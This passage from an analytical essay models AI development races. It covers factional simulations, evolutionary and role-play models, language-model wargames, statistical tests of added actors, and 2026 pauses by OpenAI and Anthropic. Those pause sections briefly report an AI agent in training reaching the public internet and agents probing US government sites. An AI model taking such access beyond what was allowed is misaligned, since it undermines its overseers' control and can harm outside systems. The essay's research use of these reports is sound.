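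| Target based on its own record | Cuts its testing, then gets used to its new position | How quickly the target adjusts |
| Target and survival point | Takes risks until failure is closer than the target | Cash and access to more of it |

To compare them, researchers would need to know the planned testing time, the actual testing time and what the tests covered for every major release. Time alone would mislead, since automated tests can make a four-week review more thorough than an older twelve-week one. Researchers would also need the developer's targets, position relative to rivals and cash reserves. Companies rarely publish their targets, so most studies infer them from past results and industry averages. That would be risky here, because the predictions depend on which comparison the company makes. Board papers and internal release plans would be much better evidence.

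Audia and Greve had 178 yearly observations of their 11 shipbuilders. Five AI developers with four major releases a year would take about nine years to produce as many, and by then the companies and their testing methods would be very different. Researchers could learn more from each release by studying how developers react when a rival unexpectedly releases a stronger model. A developer that is already testing its next model then has to decide whether to keep to its schedule. If researchers had a copy of that schedule from the day before the rival's release, they could see whether the developer shortened its tests, and whether developers further behind did so more or less than those close to the lead.

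## Simulating divided states and developers

The chain of hawks and doves left out developers and the model of missed targets left out the state, but in a real race developers and the state would affect each other. A developer that shortens its tests makes an accident more likely, an accident may strengthen the officials who want a pause, and a pause stops every developer from releasing anything. Feedback like this often makes a game impossible to solve on paper, but a modeller can still study it with agent-based simulation, by writing the rules as a computer program, running it many times and counting the results.

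A large number of actors can also force a modeller to simulate. If two states had ten offices each, and a hawk or a dove ran each office, there would be about a million possible combinations, and a table of the probabilities of moving between them would have about a trillion entries. Learning can make simulation necessary in a much smaller model, as with Bendor and Moe's agency, whose random first move could decide where enforcement ended up. But a modeller should solve any game that can be solved, because a formula shows how the result depends on every parameter, whereas a simulation covers only the settings somebody ran.

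The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down every actor, what it knows and the rule it follows.
2. Fix the order in which the actors move and the program updates its numbers.
3. Reproduce a case with a known answer.
4. Vary every parameter, including those that seem unimportant.
5. Report the distribution of results as well as the average.
6. Publish the code, with the starting values of its random-number generator, so that others can repeat the runs.

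### A race with six factions and four developers

The running example supplies most of the parts for a small simulation. States A and B each contain three factions, with C at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and influence of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives each state a mean C of 1.4. Each state also has two developers, with 65 and 35 percent of the home market and a target of 50 percent. Both states were racing just before the simulation starts. Each period then runs as follows:

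1. State A races if its mean C is below 0.76 and pauses if it is above 2.16. In between, it copies B's latest policy. B then decides by the same rule, having seen A's choice.
2. In a racing state, developers that met their targets test fully, those that missed them test briefly, and all of them release a model. In a pausing state, nobody releases anything.
3. Each release causes a serious accident with probability 1 percent after full testing and 5 percent after brief testing.
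4. In a racing state, each developer's target moves halfway to the share it held at the start of the period. A developer that tested briefly then takes 6 points of the market from one that tested fully.
5. If the rival raced, the two more worried factions each lose a fifth of their influence to the least worried one. If the rival paused, influence moves a fifth of the way back to its starting pattern. After that, if there was an accident at home, the two less worried factions each lose 60 percent of their influence to the most worried one.
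6. The program records each state's policy, mean C, tests and accidents.

The rates in step 5 are assumptions. Under them, racing strengthens the people who want to race, and accidents strengthen the people who want to stop.

| First accident in period | Mean C at the end of the period without the accident | Mean C with the accident | What the state does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.29 | Pauses |
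| 2 | 1.08 | 2.23 | Pauses |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.18 | Pauses |
| 4 | 0.87 | 2.15 | Races |

An accident in the first three periods makes the state pause, and its rival soon pauses too. With no more releases there are no more accidents, so the pause lasts. By the fourth period the least worried faction has gained so much influence that one accident is not enough to make the state pause.

In each racing state, exactly one of the two developers tests briefly in any period. The chance of at least one accident is therefore 1 − (0.99 × 0.95)², or 11.5 percent per period and 31 percent over the first three. If all four developers always tested fully, the three-period figure would be 11 percent. Brief testing thus nearly triples the chance of an early, lasting pause, an effect that appears only when the simulation includes both factions and developers. The simulation assumes that everyone survives every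 accident, so this result is not a good argument for brief testing.

The program is useful only after the third period, when the calculation becomes unmanageable by hand. By then, two accidents can have an effect that one alone cannot, and whether the rival follows depends on how long both states have been racing.

### Checking the program

A programmer can first replace the rules for factions with the chain of hawks and doves, in which both states pause in 25 percent of periods in the long run. The standard error of a share p over n independent runs is

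√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. About 95 times in 100, a correct program will therefore give a figure between 22 and 28 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Each of those runs has to be long enough for the effect of the starting state to fade. If both states start by racing, the chance that both are pausing t periods later is ((1 − 0.8^t)/2)², which is 20 percent after ten periods and 24 percent after twenty, and approaches 25 percent. Someone who stopped after ten periods could mistake the shortfall for a bug. One run of 1,000 consecutive periods also gives a less precise estimate than 1,000 independent runs, because neighbouring periods resemble each other. Its standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and it would need about 7,500 periods to match the precision of the independent runs.

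The next check uses the full program. In period 5, both states should be pausing in about 31 percent of runs and racing in the rest. The average number of states racing is then 1.4, but the distribution matters because every run has either zero or two.

Modellers should choose the order of moves as carefully as the numbers. Suppose the only accident happens to A, in period 1. With the order given above, both states pause from period 2 onwards. If they instead chose simultaneously, A would pause while B raced, and then each would copy the other's previous choice, so they would swap places every period. No government behaves like that, so a modeller who saw this pattern should suspect the timing rule.

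Step 5 is also easy to get wrong, because the order of its two updates changes the result. If the program dealt with the accident first and the rival's racing second, an accident in period 1 would leave the mean C at 1.99 instead of 2.29, and no single accident could make a state pause. Code has to specify this order, which a written description of the model could easily omit.

### Varying the assumptions

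The result depends heavily on how quickly a rival's racing moves influence.

| Influence that the more worried factions lose per period | Periods in which a first accident stops the race | Chance of this | Chance if developers always test fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 7 | 58% | 25% |
| 20% | 1 to 3 | 31% | 11% |
| 30% | 1 to 2 | 22% | 8% |

Careless testing raises the chance of a pause in every row, so that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages. But the effect disappears if an accident moves 50 percent of the other factions' influence instead of 60, because one accident is then never enough to cause a pause. At 70 percent, every accident makes the state pause, although a rival that has been racing for a long time may not follow.

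The two largest effects come from changing the baseline's own parameters, so a modeller who varied only the new rules about factions would miss them. Both states pause in period 1 without any accident when W is 0.7, and no number of accidents can stop the race when σ is 0.1.

This small model has about 18 adjustable numbers, and testing every combination of three values for each would take 387 million settings. It is more practical to vary one number at a time, then draw a few thousand random combinations and check which conclusions hold in most of them.

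### Evolutionary models of AI races

Most existing simulations of AI races come from evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate a best reply. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to 1,024 developers. Each follows one of two strategies, always complying with safety precautions or never complying. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they lose everything in a disaster.

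When the prize for winning is much larger than any profit along the way, two safe developers who tie get half of it each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast and lose it with probability p. Developers are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads without intervention only if it earns more than being unsafe in a population split evenly between the two strategies, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe but drift towards being unsafe, so regulation could help.

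Cimpeanu and colleagues first simulated a population in which every developer competes with every other, the case for which earlier work had derived these limits, and reproduced the pattern. They then changed who competes with whom. Putting developers on a grid, where each competes with four neighbours, made almost no difference, but unsafe development became much rarer in networks where a few developers have very many rivals and most have few. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by concentrating on a minority of it.

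This study's procedure is a good one to follow, because the researchers checked a known case before exploring an unknown one. Its results are a weaker guide to the present race, in which a handful of developers lead and have no large population to copy. It also treats each developer as an undivided player with a single strategy.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, offers a way to model competition inside developers using the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition within them. Suppose two developers are the same size, and 80 percent of teams at the first and 20 percent at the second are careful. The first grows by 20 percent and the second shrinks by 20 percent, which on its own would raise the overall share of careful teams from 50 to 56 percent. But inside each developer, the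 growth rate of hasty teams is 50 percentage points higher than that of careful ones. This lowers the overall share by 8 points, to 48 percent, even though the more careful developer is growing and the other is shrinking.

A model with undivided developers would get the direction wrong. But the equation only sorts past changes. To predict future ones, a modeller needs rules for who gets promoted and funded. Harré's paper provides a framework for such rules but does not simulate a race.

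### Role-play games

People can also play the actors. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the AI race, typically four teams represent governments and technology companies, and a game takes four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session with 12 players in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists themes that recur across games, including fragile international agreements and crises that suddenly change the course of the race.

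Each team has several members, so a government's move can result from a real argument among them. But the teams are the players, and nothing in these accounts suggests that members of the same team have separate goals. Ross Gruetzemacher, an organiser, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. That supports modelling the United States as more than one actor, though it is his impression and not a measured effect.

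Other exercises divide one country and leave out the rival. In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* scenario, players form a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of it. In *No Man's Land*, a game from the investment firm Lux Capital, eight players take leading roles in American AI companies, politics and defence, and have to trade off safety research against capability, and commercial competition against cooperation. The race models lack factions of this kind, but neither game has a second state with factions of its own.

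Games are also slow to repeat. Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across nine AI crisis scenarios, or about six per scenario, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. If an outcome has a 25 percent chance, the standard error of its estimated probability is 22 percentage points over four runs, against 1.4 over 1,000. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most wargames described as analytic have not dealt adequately with statistical significance, errors or control groups.

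These games are better at revealing moves the modeller had not thought of. If a player on the committee finds a way to delay a presidential order, the modeller can add that move to the program and test how often it matters.

### Language models as states

Games played by language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, seem to be both imaginative and repeatable. A researcher describes a role in a prompt, asks the model what it would do in that role, and repeats the game as often as the budget allows.

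Three early studies each had one language model represent a whole state. They are now mainly of historical interest because later models have long replaced the ones they used. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), simulated countries entered something like a cold war after very small triggers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight simulated nations choose among 27 kinds of action over 14 days, and all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) made the leaders of two fictional countries hawks or doves and ran each of three combinations 20 times. More hawks led to more armed conflict, but the paper warns against trusting the exact frequencies.

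In the more recent *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. The study comes a little closer to simulating a divided state because its six roles include both Denmark and Greenland, which belong to the same kingdom but want different things, though the United States is still a single player.

No published simulation of an AI race appears to contain two rivals that each have factions competing for influence. Bendor and Moe simulated an agency and its legislature, the RAND exercise includes a divided government, and the evolutionary models include a race. Nobody yet knows whether combining these elements would predict anything better than the baseline does.

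### People and language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested whether language models are suitable stand-ins for people in such a race. They had seven models play the two-player game from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment and compared 420 records of play by models with 340 by people. They also sorted players into four broad styles found among the human participants, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively.

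| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Most common style | Share of players with that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Aggressive start | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Cautious start | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Cautious start | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Cautious start | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Cautious start | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Aggressive start | 78% |
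| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Aggressive start | 83% |

People's play covered nearly the whole range from safe to unsafe, while most models each stayed within a narrow part of it. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play, so a similar average is poor evidence that a model plays as people do.

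Sharp, consistent play can be good play, since a player who calculated expected earnings would also change abruptly at some level of risk. In the evolutionary benchmark for this game, unsafe play falls from 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent to 2 percent at a maximum risk of 90 percent. The higher risk did not change how people played. A language model might therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a rational player but a bad one for a crowd of officials.

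A model can also choose consistently because it misunderstands the game. Pham and colleagues questioned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Far stronger models now exist, so this result is little guide to what the best of them can do, but it is a reason to test any model used in a simulation before interpreting its choices.

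### Why a persona may reproduce a cliché

Prompting language models to play the factions in a divided state, such as American hawks or Chinese doves, risks reproducing stereotypes. The models learn about a country's officials largely from speeches, journalism, foreign commentary and fiction, and records of how those officials argue in private are much rarer. Outsiders cannot even identify the factions in China's AI policy, so a modeller cannot tell whether a model's fluent portrayal of a Chinese hawk reflects knowledge or stereotype.

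Adl and Williams found signs of this problem. Models from Chinese companies weighted power systematically differently than Western models did, and all eight models became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. If a model's behavior in the same role depends on who trained it, the results partly reflect the training. Adl and Williams accept that their labels identify prompts and not real countries, and they had no human players for comparison.

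Personas also exaggerate the effect of attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues told language models how willing each company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, but the human participants' own willingness to gamble had not predicted their choices. A model told to be a hawk acts like one nearly all the time, so the modeller in effect sets the result by writing the persona.

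A simple way to test whether country names affect the result is to swap "China" and "the United States", keep the payoffs the same, and see whether the play changes. Rivera and colleagues named their nations after colours, which helps, but they based the descriptions on real countries, which a capable model might recognise. Invented settings can also affect play. The small Qwen model never chose the unsafe option when the game was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time when other stories described the same game.

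Another reason to start with plain rules is the number of responses that repeated runs would otherwise require. If six factions and four developers were each consulted once per period for 20 periods, 1,000 runs at a single setting would need 200,000 responses. A modeller could instead ask language models, or the players of a role-play game, for moves and arguments that the rules leave out, add the plausible ones to the program, and then use it for the repeated runs.

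## Testing whether the added actors improve the model

A simulation with about 18 adjustable numbers can reproduce many different histories of a race, so a close match with one history is weak evidence that its factions matter. The modeller needs a test that could show that the extra actors don't improve the model. Whether a test is fair depends on the model's purpose, and political scientists have long disagreed about that.

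### Parsimony and realism

Parsimony means using no more assumptions than the job requires. Milton Friedman gave its best-known defence in 1953, when he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. On this view, reports of feuding officials in Washington don't count against the single-actor baseline until someone shows that it predicts badly. Each added faction also gives the modeller more parameters to adjust after seeing the result.

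Realism matters most when we want to predict the effect of changing part of the system. Suppose a single-actor model and a model with a Senate ratifier have predicted past agreements equally well, and a diplomat asks what would happen if a treaty needed 51 senators instead of 67. The single-actor model has no senators, so the modeller could only guess at a new payoff function. The modeller can calculate an answer from the ratifier model, but it is only as reliable as the model's account of how the Senate works.

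Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, attacks the formal models then spreading through security studies. He judges a theory by its logical consistency and precision, its originality, and its fit with the evidence, and he gives the last two the most weight. He grants that mathematics exposes hidden assumptions, but he argues that recent models had become more technical without offering more insight, and that few scholars had tested them carefully.

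Two of his objections apply directly to models with more actors. Many models assume that players revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the optimal way to use new information, but experiments show that people do not. A logically consistent model can therefore make wrong predictions. More realistic games also tend to have several equilibria, and logic alone cannot determine which one will occur. A modeller who picks the equilibrium that matches a known outcome has made another adjustment to fit the data, one that a count of the model's parameters does not include.

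Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow reply in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* that consistency comes first, because any conclusion follows from a theory that contradicts itself, so no evidence could count against it. They add that explicit assumptions make mistakes easy to find, and give an embarrassing example of their own, a surprising equilibrium they published in 1997 with Ethan Zorick that came from a mathematical error. They also list models that researchers have tested, including some that cover politics within the state. Morrow, for example, found that American presidents were more likely to offer the Soviet Union significant arms-control concessions when the economy threatened their re-election.

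That finding is a good reason to consider including elections in a model of an AI race, but it does not show that they would improve the model's predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. Both sides of this dispute accept that evidence has to settle such questions, and Walt says he is not comparing formal models with other methods.

Johnson (2020), in *Models-As-Fables*, rejects the premise they share. Johnson argues that political scientists actually use models for conceptual purposes, as people use fables, although they usually say that they build models to generate predictions, which they then test. Unrealistic details, such as a talking fox, do not make a fable worse.

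This is a fair description of much of the work on divided states. The example of a state that keeps racing after its rival has paused shows that a shift in influence can make a race last, even though nobody has measured the weights in it. For that purpose, the modeller only needs to check whether adding actors shows a possible outcome that a model with two undivided players would miss. But anyone who tells a government that a pause will hold is making a prediction, and Johnson's argument does not remove the need to test predictions.

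### What undivided players already explain

A model with added actors should have to outperform the best single-actor model, not just the simplest, because recent single-actor models explain several kinds of behaviour that at first look like signs of internal conflict.

A company might race for years and then hold back without any change in who runs it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

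Suppose that profits grow at a rate a if both firms race, and at the slower rate ga if both stay exactly at the threshold, where there is no risk. If the yearly risk above the threshold is constant, both firms are better off pacing together once that risk exceeds

(1 − g) × a.

With a at 10 percent a year and g at 0.6, this is 4 percent a year. The firms may still race above that level, because each gains by getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh consider strategies that depend only on current capabilities and safety. Racing is then the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

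Another puzzle is why company leaders warn about AI while racing to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains this without dividing firms into separate actors, such as a worried chief executive and a reckless sales department. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita who answered Walt.) In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms increases both speed and risk, and above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them.

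The baseline's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose that AGI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that C is 4. The winner's expected payoff is then 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the loser's is −0.3 × 4 = −1.2. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather win. Such a firm also has a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, as the researchers told UChicago Harris (2026).

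*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and both have the same information. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, the countries tend to accelerate. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that countries guide their companies' choices, so it cannot represent a company that slows down while its government refuses to.

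Single-actor models also disagree with one another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals slow down only partly, and that their response depends on the prize. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If a cautious lab's rivals kept racing, that would count against one of these models but would not be evidence of factions.

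### A test that charges for extra parameters

A fair comparison between a single-actor model and a richer one takes four steps:

1. Before the event, write down the probability that each model gives to each possible outcome.
2. Measure the factions' preferences and influence from evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as earlier votes, budgets and appointments.
3. Fit both models to some of the cases, preferably the earlier ones, and compare their predictions for the rest.
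4. Penalise each model for every number fitted to the data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to apply the penalty. A model's score is

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of cases, and L is the probability that the model gives to everything that happened. The lower score wins.

Suppose the baseline gives each observed outcome a probability of 0.5, and a model with three more parameters gives it 0.6. The table leaves out the penalty for parameters that both models share.

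| Cases | Baseline's score | Richer model's score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 17.1 | Baseline |
| 27 | 37.4 | 37.5 | Baseline, narrowly |
| 28 | 38.8 | 38.6 | Richer model, narrowly |
| 50 | 69.3 | 62.8 | Richer model |

The richer model therefore has the better BIC score only once there are about 28 cases, and even then the difference is tiny. By the usual conversion of BIC scores into odds, odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would require about 49 cases. If the richer model had 13 extra parameters, roughly the number that the simulation of factions and developers adds to the baseline, it would need 187 cases just to score better than the simpler model.

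Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the richer model favors the correct outcome every time. Suppose it gives 60 percent to one of two outcomes in each case, and that outcome happens 60 percent of the time. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but each wrong prediction lowers its score more than a right one raises it, so it needs about 460 cases to beat a coin toss.

Good measurement can greatly reduce these numbers. The penalty applies only to parameters that the modeller fits to the outcomes, so a faction's influence adds no penalty if the modeller has measured it beforehand. The second step is therefore the most valuable for a model of an AI race, because there are few cases.

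### Two forecasting records

The largest comparison of this kind concerns European Union laws. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues studied 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. For each issue, experts placed the positions of the 15 governments, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and judged how much each cared about it. The researchers then compared each model's prediction with the final law.

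Procedural models, such as the Baron–Ferejohn model, follow the formal steps of lawmaking. A simple bargaining model averages the actors' positions, weighted by each actor's power and how much it cares. The best bargaining models missed the outcome by roughly 20 to 25 points on average, and most procedural models missed by about 30 or more.

These are large errors. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by only 25 points on average. Many of the issues were harder to predict, however, because they had only two possible outcomes, at the extremes of the scale, so a guess of 50 would always miss by 50.

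The result counts against the idea that more institutional detail gives better forecasts. But part of the gap may come from errors in the data, as Jonathan Slapin argued in 2014 using simulations. If the experts misplace each of the 17 actors by about 20 points, independently of one another, the errors largely cancel in a simple average, leaving an error of about 5 points, while a procedural model that depends on one decisive actor is still off by about 20. The procedural model can therefore forecast worse than the average even if it describes the process correctly.

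The EU study also treats each government as a single actor, so it does not test whether dividing governments into several actors would have helped. It does provide evidence about how to combine many players, including some support for using a weighted mean, as the running example does for C.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model, which has gone by the names Policon and Factions, does divide governments into separate actors. Analysts list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate each one's influence, preferred outcome and level of interest. A program then predicts who will challenge whom and where their positions will settle. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cite forecasts made before the events, including one on who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, published five years before Khomeini's death. They also quote Stanley Feder of the CIA, who reported that the model's forecasts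 were right about 90 percent of the time, including every time they contradicted the analysts who had supplied the data.

The 90 percent figure means little without a comparison. Feder said the agency's conventional analyses were about as accurate, and that the model's main advantage was its more precise forecasts. The cases where the model and the analysts disagreed are better evidence, but how much better depends on how many there were. If both were equally likely to be right, the model would be right in three out of three cases by luck one time in eight, but in ten out of ten only about one time in a thousand.

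Critics also object that outsiders cannot check the full record, since many of the forecasts were confidential and the software was proprietary. In 2011 Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith had to reconstruct the model from its published descriptions to examine it. An older version did worse than the weighted average on Thomson's EU data. Bueno de Mesquita reported in 2011 that a new version did better than its competitors in most tests on EU data, but the tests were not forecasts because the EU decisions were already years old.

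Neither record covers a race between rivals, but they suggest that listing the factions and measuring their positions can be useful, and that a complicated account of how the factions interact may add less than the list.

### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three slowdowns that a modeller might use as test cases.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave | End |
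|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | An incident involving the start-up Hugging Face, and signs that a coming model had critical cyberattack abilities | Better monitoring and isolation, though the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the public internet | 1 October |
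| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Planned for January |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new safeguards had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it monitored. In September it said the pause would end after further security testing and proof that it had closed the gap, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

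StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, and that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Three kinds of model would have predicted different things about these pauses.

| | Undivided firm | Firm that follows routines | Firm with shifting factions |
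|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a pause | New evidence of danger, from an accident or anything else | An accident | A gain in influence by the people who want caution |
| What ends it | Safeguards good enough for the firm | A completed repair | A loss of influence, perhaps long after the repair |
| What to look for inside the firm | A changed estimate of the risk | A standing procedure | Changes in posts or authority before the decision |

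OpenAI's September pause fits an undivided firm as well as it fits one that follows routines. Anthropic's delay counts against a model in which only accidents cause pauses. It fits an undivided firm whose view of the danger had changed. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the previous few months had convinced him that capabilities must advance more slowly.

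The baseline, however, models such a change of mind poorly. A firm that comes to see racing as more dangerous has lowered its estimate of s rather than raised its C. If s falls from 0.85 to 0.70, the cooperation threshold drops from 0.76 to 0.29, so the firm is more willing to pause alongside its rival. But the unilateral threshold rises from 2.16 to 3.06, so the firm is less willing to pause alone. The unilateral threshold rises because the formula gives a racer a head start of 1 − s, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one. Anthropic announced its delay after OpenAI had resumed training, so the baseline can explain the delay only if C is very high.

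Fudenberg and Koh's model does better, although it has no factions. In its pacing equilibrium, a leader far enough above the safety threshold pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. To test this, a modeller would have to establish which company was ahead before each pause, which is difficult when companies keep their strongest AI models private.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports the best sign of shifting factions, which is that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. This could give cautious staff more say in future decisions. But the move and the delay were both part of an effort to raise safety standards, and an undivided firm would also move staff for that reason. A shift before the delay would be better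 evidence. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), published in September by the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, said that Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this, and even an early move could have been decided by a united leadership.

The pauses do count against treating the United States as one player that directs its companies. In the week OpenAI stopped training, Donald Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A defender of the RAND model could reply that 11 days made no difference to the national race. If so, the pauses are too short to test a model of states.

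They are also too few to show whether the model needs to divide each company into several actors. Three fitted parameters can reproduce any three yes-or-no outcomes, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for the model. The predictions in the table above were also made after the events, which breaks the first rule of the test. And a list of pauses leaves out the times when a company could have paused and did not. In August, for instance, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

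A better data set would record, for every leading developer and every month, whether an incident occurred, what rivals did, who controlled the decision and whether the developer slowed down. Five developers would provide 60 observations in a year, but months at the same company resemble one another. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.3, the 60 observations would be worth only

60 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 14

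independent cases. Under the same assumption, even an endless record of five developers would never be worth more than about 17, which is short of the 28 that the richer model needs. Researchers would learn more from internal records of who argued for each pause and who had the authority to order it, because they could then measure the factions' influence instead of fitting it.
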